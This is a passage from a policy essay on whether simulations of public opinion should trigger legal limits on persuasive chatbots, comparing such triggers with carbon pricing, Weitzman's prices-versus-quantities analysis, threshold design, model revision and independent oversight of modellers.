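All three curves fit the only available observation. The linear curve reaches 25 when 50% of the population is exposed, the quadratic when 10% is, and the cubic when about 6% is. If 20% of people use the system, the law restricts it under the quadratic and cubic curves but not under the linear one.

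Measuring the index at 2% more carefully would hardly help. If its true value there is 1.3 instead of 1, the linear trigger point falls from 50% to 38% and the cubic one from 5.8% to 5.4%, so most of the gap between them remains. Lowering the threshold to bring it closer to the evidence helps more. With a threshold of 4, the three trigger points are 8%, 4% and 3.2%.

A trial at 4% exposure would also distinguish between the curves, which predict 2, 4 and 8. A chatbot regulator is better placed here than economists, who can't run a trial at 5 °C of warming. But a trial can't rule out a cascade like the one in Granovetter's crowd, because there may be no sign of it until it starts.

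### What a wrong number costs

The same modelling error does different damage in a price and in a trigger. Suppose every unit of harm avoided is worth $100, and each further unit costs more to avoid than the one before, starting from nothing. The ideal levy is $100 a unit, because developers will then avoid harm until the next unit would cost them more than it is worth. If a faulty model puts the levy at $50, they do half as much. They skip the most expensive half, so society still gets 75% of the possible gain. In general:

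share of the gain lost = (error / right price)²

An error of 20% therefore loses only 4% of the gain.

Now suppose a restriction would prevent a harm entirely and cost society $100 million a year, so the law imposes it once the modelled harm reaches $100 million. The true harm is $180 million, and the model again underestimates it by half. The model gives $90 million, so the restriction doesn't apply and society loses the whole $80 million it would have gained. If the true harm were $300 million, the same error would give $150 million and the restriction would still apply.

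With a trigger, an error therefore causes either no loss or a total loss. When the threshold is at the break-even point, as it is here, a small error does little harm, because a restriction that only just misses the threshold was barely worth having. But few thresholds are set by calculating a break-even point, and the errors may be large. At 20% exposure, for example, the linear and cubic curves differ by a factor of 100.

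Regulators can make a cutoff less abrupt by setting more than one threshold. Koessler and colleagues report that in Britain's nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk unless the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate.

### When a fixed limit is better

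Errors in a price are not always the cheaper kind. Long before his dismal theorem, Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out when a regulator who is unsure of firms' costs should set a price and when a fixed quantity. Under a price, firms do less than expected if their costs turn out to be high, so the total is uncertain. Under a quota the total is certain, but the cost isn't. Weitzman's result, with the signs arranged so that both slopes are positive, is:

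advantage of a price = σ² × (c − b) / (2c²)

In this formula, c is how fast the cost of avoiding one more unit of harm rises, b is how fast the benefit of avoiding one more unit falls, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about that cost. If σ is $10, c is $2 and b is $1, a price is better by $12.50. If b is $6, a quota is better by $50. When avoiding one more unit costs $10 more than expected, firms facing a price avoid five fewer units, which matters much more if b is large.

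Carbon dioxide is a clear case for a price. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains that five or ten years of emissions are a tiny fraction of the carbon dioxide in the air. Each tonne avoided in that time therefore brings almost the same benefit, so b is close to zero.

Quotas are better where harm rises abruptly. Weitzman's 1974 examples include the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming, and a rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Too few flights would be a disaster and extra ones would be useless, so the government should order the number needed instead of offering a price and seeing how many planes turn up. Quotas are also more practical when a pass-or-fail test is cheap and continuous measurement is expensive.

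By the same reasoning, a limit on exposure would be better than a levy if a chatbot could set off a cascade, but only if the regulator knows roughly what level of exposure would trigger it. Suppose harm jumps by 100 at some level of exposure between 5% and 15%, with every level equally likely. Expected harm then rises by a steady 10 for each percentage point in that range, so b is zero there, which favours a levy. The case for a limit is strongest at 5%, where the danger begins.

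Weitzman thought that planners who are unsure of the curves would often prefer quantities, to avoid very bad mistakes. In his comparison, uncertainty about the size of the benefits favors neither prices nor quantities unless it is correlated with uncertainty about costs. So doubts about a damage function are not, by themselves, an argument for a levy.

His result doesn't justify every trigger, though. In his model, the regulator announces a quota that firms can plan for. Firms can't plan with the same certainty for a threshold that depends on the next run of a simulation.

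### Writing the rule

Governments have used climate models most successfully when they chose a limit in public and asked the models what it implied. Britain has used target-consistent pricing since 2009, whereas the American price, which relied on damage estimates, swung between $1 and $190. A legislature could likewise decide that chatbots may move average opinion by no more than 5 points, and modellers could run the earlier formula backwards to find the share of people who may use them:

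e = S × (1 − w) / d

If the chatbot moves each user by 3 points, the answer is 83% when w is 0.5 and 33% when w is 0.8. Modellers would still argue about w, but how much influence is acceptable would be a public decision that they couldn't change by adjusting an equation.

The trigger should be something people can observe. Switzerland's levy on heating fuels depended on a national statistic, so nobody had to defend an IAM. A law on chatbots could use the share of adults who turn to them for political advice, which can be estimated from surveys and developers' records. The simulation would help choose the threshold once and then play no part in deciding whether the law applied. Measuring exposure in this way also gives earlier warning than measuring harm, much as emissions give earlier warning than temperature.

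Such a measure needs careful wording, because a developer could otherwise evade it by splitting one product into two or relabeling political conversations. The law must also state whether it counts one chatbot or all of them, so that no one can argue, as EPA did about American vehicles, that regulating one source is futile.

No threshold should rest on a single study. The NGFS roughly tripled its projected loss for 2050 largely because of one paper, which Kotz and his colleagues later retracted. Using several models protects against this only if they are independent of one another, and the 2009 version of PAGE was not independent of the others. Ten simulations that use the same language model may share its quirks, so a regulator should repeat the runs with different language models. In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, this would have exposed the difference between 76 points and 1 point.

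According to Jackson and colleagues, the experts at the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling also favoured using several models over one, reasoning that agreement between different models raises confidence and disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. Two models might estimate very different amounts of damage and still rank the same safeguard first. That agreement helps in choosing safeguards but not in setting a trigger, which depends on the amount of damage. Jackson and colleagues also mention weighting models by how well they have predicted, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can check their predictions every day. A persuasion model could be scored similarly against experiments, but a model of an unprecedented catastrophe could not.

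Revisions need a timetable. The National Academies recommended updating the social cost of carbon about every five years, but its largest changes followed changes of president. The NGFS moved too quickly, adopting a damage function seven months after it was published. Workshop participants thought a fixed calendar alone would sometimes be too slow and sometimes wasteful. They also wanted new evidence to prompt updates, such as the release of a much more capable model or the failure of a core assumption. A law could require regular reviews, list the events that would bring a review forward, and set a waiting period for other researchers to try to reproduce a new result before it can change the threshold.

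Revisions also affect behaviour before they happen. Pizer and Prest (2016), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, point out that when firms can trade permits across time, today's price matches the expected future price. An AI developer that expects a looser limit next year has a similar reason to delay building safeguards, so the grounds for changing a threshold should be public and predictable.

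The law should also specify what applies if the model is withdrawn. When memorandum M-25-27 directed American agencies to stop pricing most emissions, the effective price became zero. A better rule would keep the last reviewed threshold in force for a period such as a year, then switch to a simpler limit on exposure. The fallback needs an end date because old numbers can stay in use too long, as they have in Washington State.

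### Who should run the model?

A company that simulates the effects of its own product has a strong interest in getting a result just below the limit rather than just above it. Some workshop participants nevertheless wanted developers to build at least the basic risk models, with outside evaluators free to challenge or extend them using independent information. Participants also warned that an organisation should not sell services to a developer and later audit it. Outside researchers found the errors in the Kotz study's data, which supports the case for outside evaluators.

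The workshop dealt with catastrophic misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and some of its advice does not suit diffuse harm. Participants thought that modellers could share a model's structure more freely than its detailed parameters, because the parameters might help an attacker. That is sensible for a model of a biological attack, but publishing w in a simulation of public opinion carries no such danger, and outsiders need to see w more than any other number.

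Participants also saw the appeal of a body like the IPCC, which would compare independently built models and publish a single assessment. But they thought that working by consensus had exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and Jackson and colleagues expect AI developers to press for low estimates too. They add that the IPCC's outputs have understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. This complaint is weak because most outcomes should fall below the upper range. The misuse of RCP8.5 also shows that errors can lead to overestimates.

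The IPCC, which has no model of its own and doesn't set limits, was useful partly because dozens of teams were already running comparable climate and energy models. Social simulation has no such community yet, so a new panel would have little to compare. Governments that want such a panel should probably begin by paying several independent groups to model the same question.

UNRIC's *AI explained* reports that the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2025, with 40 experts and a "scientific rather than regulatory" role. According to the United Nations, the panel's members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company, which should reduce some of the pressure that the workshop feared. The panel could judge whether simulations are good enough to use, but a regulator would still have to decide what to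 do with the results.

Kolt and colleagues would give regulators wide discretion. They doubt that detailed rules can anticipate every contingency in a complex system, and they see advantages in open-ended standards that don't specify in advance which evidence will lead to action. This is an argument against any automatic trigger, but the swings in the American carbon price show the risk of so much discretion.

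With the endangerment finding, officials had discretion in judging the evidence, but once they found endangerment, they had to regulate. A law on AI could work similarly and require the regulator to weigh and publish the evidence, with simulations as one part of it.

### Are the alternatives any better?

Supporters of simulation can fairly reply that capability thresholds are arbitrary too. Koessler and colleagues recommend relying on them for now, but say it is unclear whether companies' existing thresholds keep risk at an acceptable level. Even when a threshold is set arbitrarily, though, it can be possible to measure reliably whether it has been crossed. The 2 °C limit was a compromise, but anyone could check how close the world was to it. Other laboratories can repeat a well-documented hacking test, whereas a simulation of a society may produce different results when someone reformats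 the instructions.

Capability thresholds can also miss diffuse harm, because a chatbot whose abilities stay the same can become dangerous as its audience grows from 2% to 50% of the population. A limit on exposure or measured persuasion is therefore a better alternative to a simulation trigger than a capability threshold alone.

Another objection is that AI develops too fast to allow the slow improvement that climate models have had. IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, reports that the UN panel warned in its first assessment that safeguards can't keep pace with the technology. Kolt and colleagues give a reason to act on incomplete evidence: when a harm spreads exponentially, delay multiplies the damage, while the burden of early precautions usually just adds up. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before anyone knows how bad the disease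 is.

The exposure example shows when that argument is strong. If exposure starts at 2% and doubles every month, the index reaches 25 after about 1.5 months on the cubic curve, 2.3 on the quadratic and 4.6 on the linear. A regulator that needs six months to impose a restriction should start at once, whichever curve is right. If exposure instead grows by one percentage point a year, the index reaches 25 after about 4, 8 and 48 years respectively, and the regulator has time to find out which curve is right.

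Fast growth makes the choice of curve matter less for timing, but it doesn't make the simulation more accurate, and it makes the simulation go out of date sooner. A developer that replaces the language model behind its simulated citizens has to repeat the checks, because the new model may respond differently to the same instructions.

The climate record gives some support to a third objection, that a poor estimate may prompt action sooner than no estimate. Even the $7 that American regulators adopted in 2008 was closer to most later estimates than the zero it replaced. But a poor estimate can also prevent action. A government that relied only on FUND's slightly negative price from 2010 would have had no reason to cut emissions. When action depends on a trigger, an estimate that is too low makes a harmful situation appear safe.

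A government could keep most of the benefit of simulations by using them to decide when to start an inquiry, but never to clear a product. Suppose that an index above 25 triggers a three-month study costing $2 million. A false alarm would then lead to a $2 million study rather than a needless ban. If $200 million of harm is at stake, the study is worth its cost if it has at least a 1% chance of preventing that harm. An index below 25 would give the developer no legal protection, because the simulation might have left out whatever causes the harm.

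This use of simulation is close to the one Chen recommends. Older agent-based models had sliders and were run in batches, which encouraged people to vary the assumptions and see what changed. When a simulation produces fluent language, policymakers are tempted to treat its output as a reliable prediction. Chen wants them to explore many runs instead and treat the differences as information. In the chatbot example, they would soon find that the result depends heavily on w. The inquiry could then measure w directly by giving the chatbot to some members of a group of friends and tracking the opinions of the others.
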